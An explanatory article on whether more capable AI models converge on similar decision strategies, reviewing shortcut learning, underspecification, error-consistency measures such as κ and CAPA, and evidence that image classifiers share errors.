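# Do more capable AI models converge on fewer decision strategies?

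## What a decision strategy is, and what it would mean for strategies to converge

In machine learning, a decision strategy is the rule by which a model turns features of an input into an answer. An image classifier, for example, may label a photograph "cow" based on the animal's outline, the texture of its coat or the grass under its feet. Features used in this way are called cues. Two models can be equally accurate while relying on different cues, so we cannot infer a model's strategy from its test score alone. Strategies converge if models rely on more similar cues as they become more capable. Capability here means how well a model performs across tasks, which most researchers measure by accuracy on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or images).

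Convergence matters to anyone who combines several models or uses one to check another, because both practices rely on one model being right where another is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reported that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Whether that means the models use the same decision strategy depends on what counts as the same strategy.

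### Two ways to recognise a cow

Two classifiers that detect cows in photographs might each get 900 of 1,000 test photographs right while using different strategies. One relies on the cow's outline, and it fails when a fence hides half the cow or when the cow faces the camera head-on. The other relies on grass, so it misses cows in barns and on beaches and wrongly reports cows in empty meadows. The grass rule scores as well as the outline rule because most cows in the test stand on pasture and most of the other photographs show streets and rooms.

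*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes real cases close to this example. Some image networks recognise cows on grassland but miss them elsewhere, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass is a shortcut, the paper's term for a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and in ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, can expose a shortcut. On photographs of cows at the seaside, the outline classifier would keep most of its 90% accuracy, while the grass classifier would lose nearly all of it.

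### Four claims that go by one name

People who say that models are converging may mean any of these:

- One model uses fewer cues than its predecessors did.
- Different models fail on the same items.
- The internal representations of different models (the numbers that a network computes between input and output) grow alike.
- One model gives less varied answers or solutions when someone samples it repeatedly on the same question.

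The number of cues that models use doesn't determine whether they fail on the same inputs. The cow classifiers each use a single cue, yet they fail on different photographs. Two other classifiers could weigh outline, coat, horns and background in the same proportions, and they would use many cues but fail together. A shared failure also doesn't prove a shared strategy, because even the outline and grass classifiers will both fail on a photograph taken at night, when neither outline nor grass is visible.

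Two networks can also work almost identically inside and still make different mistakes. Suppose both compute outline and grass in exactly the same way, but in the last step one uses the outline and the other uses the grass. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that in small networks with two linear layers, neither the internal representation nor the output determines the other. Such a network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get its internal representation, then multiplies the result by W₂ to get its output, W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, leaves every output the same because the two Qs cancel, but the internal representation may look entirely different. Changing only W₂ keeps the representation the same but can change the outputs. The representation is less free to vary in networks that must keep working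 when noise disturbs their weights, because they need representations that reflect the task. In real language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that representations were slightly more alike where two models gave different answers than where they gave the same one.

A language model that generates text with an element of chance can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Even if each model's answers are consistent, different models can still disagree. If asked a hundred times how to tell a cow from a horse, one model might mention the outline every time, while another might mention the horns every time.

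Training can make a model more accurate while reducing the variety of its solutions. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained a model to write database queries by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for queries that return the right result. Accuracy on a single try rose from 25% to between 52% and 56%. But over 128 tries per question, the four existing training methods they tested kept only 34–39% of the distinct correct query structures that the untrained model had produced. Some of the missing structures may only have become too rare to appear in 128 tries. The usual score, the share of questions solved at least once, does not measure this loss. Their own method, which replays a stored collection of varied solutions during training, and one of the existing methods both solved about 74% of questions at least once in 128 tries, but theirs found 9.1 distinct correct structures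 per question and the existing method found 6.2. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports a similar effect from fine-tuning on board games, where models often lost more variety in their moves than their gain in accuracy required.

Whether *different* models resemble each other has to be measured separately. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured similarity both within and between models on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses per request from each model and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Within a model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases; between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Their figure for randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, is a weak baseline because random pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong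 Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some of it remained in their stricter comparison.

### Why strategies might narrow

The case for narrowing starts from a diagram of nested sets by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. The outermost set holds every possible decision rule, most of them useless. The next set holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these only memorise, such as a classifier that stores every training photograph and so labels them all correctly but fails on new ones. A smaller set holds the rules that also pass an ordinary test on new photographs from the same source, including both the outline rule and the grass rule. The innermost set holds the rules that also pass out-of-distribution tests, which the grass rule fails.

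In a toy experiment from the same paper, a simple network was trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller), or going by location. All three pass an ordinary test, so the test can't show which one the network learned. The network had learned location, and it fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted the answer.

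Adding a test can remove rules from the surviving set but can never put any back. If a more capable model is one that passes more tests, or harder ones, then more capable models must draw their strategies from a smaller pool, and any two of them are more likely to have similar strategies. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies the same reasoning to representations. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it in *Contravariance Theory*, building on an informal argument by Cao and Yamins. They consider two networks of similar layout that solve the same sufficiently hard task with hardly any units to spare. They prove that if a linear transformation maps one network's last layer onto the other's, the earlier layers match as well, down to individual units. The result depends on the networks having hardly any spare units, but modern networks typically have far more weights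 than their training task determines.

More accurate models have fewer possible patterns of errors, but they don't necessarily share more of their mistakes. On a test of 1,000 photographs, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to get exactly 100 wrong and about 10⁸⁵ ways to get exactly 50 wrong, so going from 90% to 95% accuracy eliminates almost every possible pattern. But if two models' errors fell at random, they would share about 10% of their errors at 90% accuracy and only 5% at 95%. A larger overlap would require something that makes both models fail on the same photographs.

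Scoring higher on the same benchmark differs from passing an additional test. The grass classifier might improve from 90% to 95% by learning which shades of green go with cattle, while still relying on grass.

### Why many strategies might survive

The opposing argument is that many different rules can reach the same high score. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same facts. Suppose a statistician wants to predict a quantity using the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and Breiman noted that many of them generally come within 1% of the lowest error. The first two of his three example equations have no variable in common. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only its random starting weights,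 and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Noisy data tend to allow more of these near-equal models, at least in the specific cases for which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites a proof, so the room for different strategies probably varies a good deal from task to task.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the effect in networks of practical size. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source, a problem D'Amour (2021) later linked explicitly to Breiman's in *Revisiting Rashomon*. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number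 that sets the random elements of training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9% and varied by about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the variation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of copies gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase is unavoidable because the copies got only about 26% of ObjectNet right, and models that are often wrong can disagree more often. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also differed by more than random errors would explain, which was not true on ImageNet. Some copies handled the shift better than others, and their ImageNet scores did not reveal which. The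 same team found that copies of the language model BERT with similar test scores relied to very different degrees on gender stereotypes about professions.

Capability may reduce this multiplicity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with a larger classifier that reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and its copies disagreed on only 6% of ImageNet photographs and 25% of ObjectNet photographs. This is weak evidence, because all the copies started from one pretrained network and higher accuracy leaves less room to disagree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, offer better evidence. They compared language models that differed only in seed and found that the larger ones became more similar again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. However, they compared the probabilities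 that the models assign to the next piece of text, and two models can give similar probabilities while relying on different cues.

The two arguments are compatible, because stricter tests shrink the pool of rules while an ordinary benchmark leaves it large. Neither argument establishes which rule from the pool a model will learn, and the outcome is far from random. A convolutional network could not have learned the stars-and-moons shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. Models with a common design and common data may therefore learn the same rule even when thousands of others would have scored as well, and capability would not be the cause of that convergence.

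### Why right answers reveal little

How often two models are right together does not show whether they use the same strategy, because this overlap rises with accuracy whatever the strategies are. Each photograph has one right answer, and more accurate models give it more often. Goel and colleagues point out that two models with 50% accuracy can fail on completely different items, in which case they are never right together. The two cow classifiers are each 90% accurate, so they must both be right on at least 800 of the 1,000 photographs, even if they share no mistakes. At 99% accuracy, the minimum would be 980.

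Wrong answers are more informative than right ones about whether two models share a strategy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed comparing which items two deciders get wrong, with a correction for the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. It called this measure error consistency. Models that share a strategy should make the same errors, so errors that do not overlap count strongly against a shared strategy. Overlapping errors do not establish a shared strategy, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. The paper gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different steps, and it reserves the word "strategy" for the steps. Comparing outputs could not tell the two apart, so behavioural evidence can show which features an answer depends on but does not settle what the intermediate computation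 is.

Good models also make few errors on ordinary inputs. In the *Beyond accuracy* experiments, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time on standard ImageNet photographs, which left few errors to compare. The experiments therefore also used altered images: line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and notes that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences between models.

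Altered images can distinguish the two cow classifiers. One set shows the cows cut out and pasted onto sand, and the other shows the meadows without the cows. The outline classifier will detect cows in the first set and the grass classifier in the second, so two models with identical scores on the original pictures will disagree on almost all the altered ones. However, an altered image tests only the cues that it alters. Two classifiers that both detect the cow on sand might still differ in how they use the texture of its coat, and testing that would require another set of pictures.

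## How shared errors are measured

The simplest way to compare two models is to count the questions that both get right or both get wrong. This raw agreement rises with accuracy even if each model's errors fall on random questions. In that case, two models with 50% accuracy will both be right on 25% of the questions and both be wrong on another 25%, so they agree on half. At 90% accuracy they will agree on 82% (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%), and at 99% accuracy they will agree on 98%. Models would therefore seem to converge as they improved, even if their strategies stayed as different as before. *Beyond accuracy* proposes a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this effect of accuracy.

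### Error consistency

If two models have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, both are right with probability a·b and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding the two gives:

chance agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models actually reach:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

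Geirhos and colleagues took the formula from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that measures how well two people agree when they sort items into categories. They applied it to each decider's list of right and wrong results. κ is 0 when the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, 1 when both deciders fail on exactly the same items, and negative when they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and fail together on 50. Each then fails alone on 50, and both are right on 850. They are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, against 82% expected by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Counting shared errors gives the same result. Independent models would share about 10 errors and identical models all 100, and 50 is 44% of the way from 10 to 100. If the models shared no errors, κ would be −0.11, because zero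 is only 10 below the number expected by chance.

When two models are equally accurate, κ equals φ, the ordinary correlation between their lists of right and wrong results. κ can also be approximated by simulation. For each model, *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and models on questions about images, simulated 100 responders with exactly the same accuracy but randomly placed errors. Dividing the observed disagreement by the simulated disagreement gives approximately 1 − κ.

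### κ as a copying probability

A κ of 0.44 is hard to picture, but Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found a concrete way to read it. Imagine that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share p of the questions. On the rest it is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the other model. The two agree on every copied question and at the chance rate on the others:

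observed agreement = p + (1 − p) × chance agreement

Substituting this into the formula for κ gives p. In the worked example, the models' errors overlap as much as if one model had copied the other's results on 44% of the questions. Shared training data could produce the same figure without any copying, and so could a set of questions that every model finds hard.

If the accuracies differ, κ equals the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on which model does the copying. The factor is 1 when the copied decider is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing several networks with people use images that people get right about half the time. κ is then the share of the human results that each network appears to copy, regardless of the network's accuracy.

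### Unequal accuracies put a limit on κ

Two models with different accuracies, a and b, cannot fail on all the same questions, so their highest possible agreement is 1 − |a − b|. On 1,000 questions, a model with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors and one with 99% makes 10. Even if the weaker model shares all 10 of the better model's errors, they disagree on 40 questions and agree on 96%. Chance agreement is 94.1%, so κ cannot exceed (0.960 − 0.941)/(1 − 0.941) = 0.32. The correlation φ has a higher limit, 0.44. A gap of four percentage points matters much less at lower accuracies. For models with 60% and 64% accuracy, κ can reach 0.92.

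The copying interpretation is also ambiguous here, because a κ of 0.32 between these models fits two cases equally well. The 99% accurate model could be copying 20% of the weaker model's results and getting everything else right, or the 95% accurate model could be copying 96% of the better model's results and getting everything else wrong.

If only one model is perfect, κ is 0 however the other performs, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in their appendix that κ still depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for it. In their test on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, scored by shape, people averaged 78% and the network ResNet-50 scored 18%. At those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.12. The average κ between ResNet-50 and people was 0.068, against 0.331 between pairs of people, so the network's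 low κ partly reflects its low accuracy. Klein and colleagues found similar mismatches in accuracy in many conditions of a later benchmark.

κ can rise just because models' accuracies have become more similar, even if their decision strategies have not. If two models in one generation score 95% and 99%, and two in the next both score 99%, the maximum possible κ rises from 0.32 to 1. Comparing only models of similar accuracy removes most of this problem.

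### How many questions a reliable κ needs

κ depends on a fairly small number of errors, so it varies considerably with the choice of questions. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. From a test of N questions, they draw N at random with replacement, keeping the two models' results on each question together, and recompute κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval.

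In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the difference that the best-known benchmark had reported between human–human and human–machine consistency. Intervals are wider when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Small samples at those extremes also bias the estimate downwards, because some resamples contain no errors by one of the models and so give a κ of 0. As a rule of thumb, they advise at least 1,000 trials per decider and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. The worked example above just meets these limits, and its κ of 0.44 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.54.

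Many published comparisons had far less data and reported no intervals. Klein and colleagues reanalysed two of them:

- **Model-vs-Human** (2021) ranked 52 image models by their error consistency with people on distorted photographs. It usually had only four to six human observers and 160 to 640 images per condition. After bootstrapping, no model's interval was separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable: Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 across resamples. The main finding also survived, as people were still more consistent with each other than models were with people.
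- **Brain-Score** ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, and uses the same human data for part of its score. A network trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. This result is less direct, because Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers. Klein and colleagues had to simulate them from the copying model, with assumed accuracies.

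Showing that one image model makes slightly more human-like errors than another usually takes more data than these benchmarks contain. Sampling error is a much smaller problem for language models, which can easily be tested on thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two leaderboards with more than 12,000 questions each. At that size, a κ of 0.5 at 75% accuracy has a confidence interval only about 0.04 wide. However, the interval accounts only for random variation in which questions were drawn, so a benchmark full of unusual questions would give a precise but unrepresentative estimate.

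### CAPA: counting which wrong answer, and how confidently

Goel and colleagues found two faults in κ as a way to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. First, κ counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If two models with 50% accuracy fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong options, κ is 1, although they never make the same mistake. Second, κ uses only each model's top answer. A model that gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% counts as disagreeing with one that gives them 51% and 49%, though the two are almost identical. A model that gives an option a 99% probability also counts as agreeing fully with one that gives it 51%.

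Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA, written κp), a replacement for κ, keeps the same form but changes how both observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are calculated. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over all options o of p₁(o)·p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Observed agreement is the average of this sum over all questions. Models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing.

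For chance agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. Independent models both choose it with probability p̄₁·p̄₂ and both miss it with probability (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂). Goel and colleagues assume that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. On a question with k options, two models that both miss therefore coincide with probability 1/(k − 1):

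chance agreement = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and always put all their probability on one option, have a chance agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653. If they give the same answer to 78% of the questions, κp = (0.78 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.37. With only two options and no probabilities, there is only one way to be wrong, so κp reduces to κ.

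Because κp is calculated from probabilities, it depends on how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions of two options each. One model puts 90% and 80% on the first option, the other puts 70% and 60% on it, and the first option is correct for only one question. Both models choose the same options, so κ is 1, but κp is 0.21. Comparing the more confident model with itself gives only 0.49. If both models became certain of the same choices, κp would rise to 1 even though their answers hadn't changed. Goel and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage, because models agree more strongly when they are nearly certain of a shared answer. But it also means that a rise in κp among newer models could partly reflect growing confidence. Goel and colleagues did find consistent trends with alternative measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole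 rise.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, the both-wrong agreement rate. This is the share of questions with the same wrong answer from both models, among the questions both get wrong. It leaves out right answers, on which accurate models must agree anyway. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so it works for commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

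If two models both answer a question wrongly and choose at random among the wrong options, they pick the same one with probability 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. With four options, that is one third. One of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used has questions with three to ten options, and more than 80% have ten. Averaging 1/(k − 1) over its questions gives a chance level of 12.7%. An agreement rate of 40% would be slightly above chance on a four-option test but about three times the chance level on this leaderboard.

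Assuming that models choose wrong answers at random can understate how often they agree by chance, because models may favor some options over others. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that the position of an option accounted for part of some models' apparent confidence. Suppose that, whenever the right answer is D, two models that miss it choose A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. They will give the same wrong answer on 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of those questions, compared with 33% if they chose at random, even if nothing about the questions leads them to the same answer. Ding used a baseline that preserves how often each model picks each option, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic still shared more wrong answers than it predicted in two of the three comparisons.

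*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) builds the same kind of correction into a measure called Misclassification Agreement. The measure applies Cohen's formula to the shared errors alone and calculates chance agreement from how often each system gives each answer. If the two models in the example gave the same answer on 60% of their shared errors, the score would be (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) = 0.29, while a chance level of one third would give 0.40. The measure suits image classification, where a label such as "cat" means the same thing in every picture, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it alongside κ. On multiple-choice tests, the letter B stands for something different in each question, so the measure corrects for models' tendency to pick certain letters but not for some wrong options being more plausible than others.

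### What each measure leaves out

The measures can give very different results for the same pair of models. The table shows four possible pairs. In each pair, both models get 80% of 1,000 four-option questions right and put all their probability on one answer to each question.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | κ | κp | Both-wrong agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 33% |
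| 40 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 80% |
| 150 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 20% |

κ doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models give, so with 40 shared failures it is 0 whether they give the same wrong answer on 13 of them or on all 40. The both-wrong agreement rate doesn't depend on how often the models fail together. It can be 100% whether a pair fails together only as often as chance predicts or five times as often. κp reflects both kinds of overlap but combines them into one number. It is 0.37 both for a pair that shares 100 failures and usually gives the same wrong answer and for a pair that shares 150 failures and usually gives different ones. A study that reports only κp therefore can't show which kind of similarity its models have.

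Changing how chance agreement is estimated can even reverse a trend. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that classified companies' annual filings by their debt covenants (conditions that lenders attach to loans). When the rule for which documents to include changed, Cohen's κ rose by 0.008 to 0.016 in all six pairs of systems, while Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, fell by 0.004 to 0.009. The two coefficients moved in opposite directions only because positive cases had become closer to half of the total, which lowers the chance term in κ and raises the one in AC1. These changes are tiny, but some of the differences between models that researchers want to interpret are also tiny.

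All the measures of shared error also require the right answers. A statistical model in the same paper estimated each system's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone, and its estimates were high for all four systems. Such a method can't detect an error that every system makes, because a unanimous wrong answer produces the same pattern of agreement as a unanimous right one.

### Why similar errors are evidence but not proof

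Geirhos and colleagues cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated variables have at least an indirect causal link. If two models' errors overlap well beyond chance, that link could be a shared strategy, but it could also be the difficulty of the questions. All the chance estimates above treat every question as equally hard, so two models with quite different strategies will get a positive κ if both do worse on blurred photographs or obscure facts. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that when a model is compared with a group of people, κ is a rescaled covariance between the model's results and the share of people who get each item right. It therefore measures whether the model tends to get wrong the same items that people do.

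Giving the same wrong answer is usually stronger evidence of a shared strategy than failing the same question, especially when there are many options. Xu and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may have misunderstood the material in the same way, but the questions may also be ambiguous. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 language models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of them the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare in that benchmark, but they are the ones on which good models agree most.

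Some direct evidence supports treating errors as a sign of what happens inside a model. In tests on images and videos, Xu and colleagues found that Misclassification Agreement correlated strongly with measures of similarity between systems' internal computations. Even with a strong correlation across many pairs of systems, some pairs could still make the same errors in different ways.

Dissimilar errors are stronger evidence against a shared strategy, but only if the models' accuracies allow a higher κ. A κ of 0.05 is good evidence that two models with 75% accuracy decide differently, but it is close to the highest κ possible between a model with 75% accuracy and one with 99%.

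## Do accurate image classifiers fail on the same images?

Image classifiers trained on the same photographs fail on the same images far more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone. This was already true of weak networks, so higher accuracy did not create the overlap. Models trained on different data share fewer errors. Models can share mistakes that people don't make, so their agreement with people has to be measured separately.

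### Early evidence

The first large comparison was made to explain why replications had found little sign that ImageNet classifiers were overfitted to their test photographs, meaning that they did much worse on new ones, even though researchers had tuned models against the same photographs for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) attributed this to the similarity of the models, since testing many models that behave alike adds little more risk of overfitting than testing a few. It compared 66 classifiers in all 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, while independent errors would have given 62%. These averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6, and two models of average accuracy (76%) would share about 70% of their errors. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs and all 66 were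 wrong on 4.7%. If their errors had been independent, practically no photograph would have fallen into either group.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measured how often, among the same 66 models, a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong. This happened less often when the stronger model was more accurate. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors of any kind. But the pattern is consistent with better models mostly fixing errors that weaker models also make, while adding few new ones.

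Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that the overlap exists throughout training. They trained 27 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting weights and recorded which images each copy classified correctly after each pass through the training data. Within a few passes, all the copies classified the same small group of images correctly and got most of the others wrong. With further training, the copies learned to classify more images correctly, in nearly the same order.

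Different architectures also learned the images in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early the networks learned it and correlated the scores. The correlation was 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet was much weaker, with a final error rate of 45% compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

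This common order disappeared when networks had to classify artificial striped patches, points from two overlapping clouds, or photographs with randomly shuffled labels. It also depended on the kind of learner, so an image that neural networks learn early is not necessarily easy for other learners. AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple rules, learned the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the neural networks' order. When AdaBoost used features from a trained network, its accuracy rose sharply but the correlation fell to 0.05.

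### Sixteen networks and ten people

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare 16 convolutional networks with each other and with people. The networks ranged from AlexNet to ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images were 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. Two people in another experiment had classified ordinary ImageNet photographs.

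| Images | Network accuracy | Human accuracy | κ between networks | κ between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture (scored by shape) | 12–27% | 62–86% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Line drawings | 14–38% | 61–96% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 24–56% | 64–85% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary photographs | about 96% | about 96% | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Networks were more consistent with each other than people were on all four kinds of image. Unequal accuracies can't explain this result for silhouettes, because they lower the maximum possible κ, and accuracy varied more among the networks than among the people. Part of the difference may come from lapses of attention. A person who sees an image for a fifth of a second will sometimes miss it, while these networks always give the same answer to the same image.

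The networks got so few of the altered images right that a high κ there mostly reflects overlap in those few correct answers. If two networks each get 20% of the conflict images right, a κ of 0.62 means both are right on about 14% of them, versus 4% expected by chance. On ordinary photographs, networks make few errors, so κ mostly reflects overlap in those errors. Two networks with 96% accuracy and a κ of 0.45 share nearly half of their errors, versus 4% if the errors were independent.

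The most consistent pair was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, with a κ of 0.793. These networks have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but depth and wiring apparently had little influence on which images a network got wrong. All 16 networks used convolution (applying the same small filters across the whole image) and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs and labels with the same method. Any of these shared features could have produced the overlap, and the experiment can't separate them. But the overlap extended to networks with quite different accuracies, which counts against capability as the cause.

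### Images that nearly every model gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested the possible causes one at a time by training versions of ResNet-18 with a single change each: the architecture, optimiser, batch size, learning rate, starting weights, order of the data or sample of training images. κ with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture affected κ no more than allowing tiny random variations in the graphics hardware's arithmetic. All the networks had accuracies between 66% and 71%, so differences in accuracy hardly limited κ.

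A κ of 0.7 is compatible with the differences that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found between retrained copies of ResNet-50. At the accuracy of those copies, a κ of 0.7 means that one copy is right and the other wrong on about 11% of the photographs. Their labels differed on 16%, but that figure also includes photographs that both copies got wrong in different ways.

Meding and colleagues traced the agreement to the images. All 13 versions of the network classified the same 48.2% of the ImageNet photographs correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. They then repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer (which relates patches of an image to each other instead of using convolution), a network that only sees small local patches, and the image-and-caption model CLIP. Allowing one exception per photograph, they found that 46.0% were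 "trivial" (all models classified them correctly) and 11.5% were "impossible" (all models classified them incorrectly). Mislabelled photographs explained only a small part of the impossible group.

After the researchers removed the trivial and impossible photographs, κ fell sharply and in many pairs came close to zero. They concluded that the models had learned different decision boundaries, and that the removed images had hidden this. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers used the models' agreement to choose which images to remove. With only two equally accurate models, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements, and κ would be −1 even if the models were nearly identical. With 11 or 13 models the effect is weaker, but it still lowers κ. The experiment shows that the models differ on many of the remaining photographs, about 40%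 of the total, but the low κ there overstates how independent the models are.

People can often tell which images the networks will get wrong. When shown one trivial and one impossible photograph, observers with no training in machine learning picked the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. In a second experiment, observers described 300 photographs. The models averaged 64% accuracy on photographs with a clear main object category and 37% on those without one, and 61% on normal presentations of objects and 34% on very odd ones. Crowded or unusual scenes therefore account for some of the shared errors, but none of the factors tested explained them fully.

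### Different training, different errors

Most models in these comparisons had learned from the same labelled photographs. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) pointed out in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* that this could make accurate models look more alike than accuracy requires. They collected 82 models, compared them with a ResNet-50 with 76.5% ImageNet accuracy, and grouped them by how their training differed from it. These differences, from smallest to largest, were in random starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective and training data.

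The main comparison covered only models with 74–78% accuracy and used the number of photographs that exactly one model in each pair got right. If two models in that range made errors independently, exactly one would be right on 34–38% of the photographs, so a large change in the count must reflect a change in how much their errors overlap. The count rose steadily from the first group to the last. Models trained on different data with a different method shared the fewest errors with the ResNet-50, although they were just as accurate.

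The largest contrast was with ALIGN, a model trained on images and captions from the web. ALIGN had 75.5% accuracy, and a combination of the two models reached 83.4%. The combination can rarely be right when both models are wrong, so the κ between them was at most about 0.6. The true value may be much lower, but we can't determine it from the combination's accuracy.

The models also specialised, with CLIP doing better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects, probably because they were trained on different pictures. Models that differed only in architecture specialised less, and not by subject. This fits Meding and colleagues' finding that architecture has little effect on errors. However, the group with a different objective contained only two models, and the models with the least overlap tended to differ in both objective and data. The comparison therefore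 shows that training strongly affects which images equally accurate models get wrong, but not which part of training matters most.

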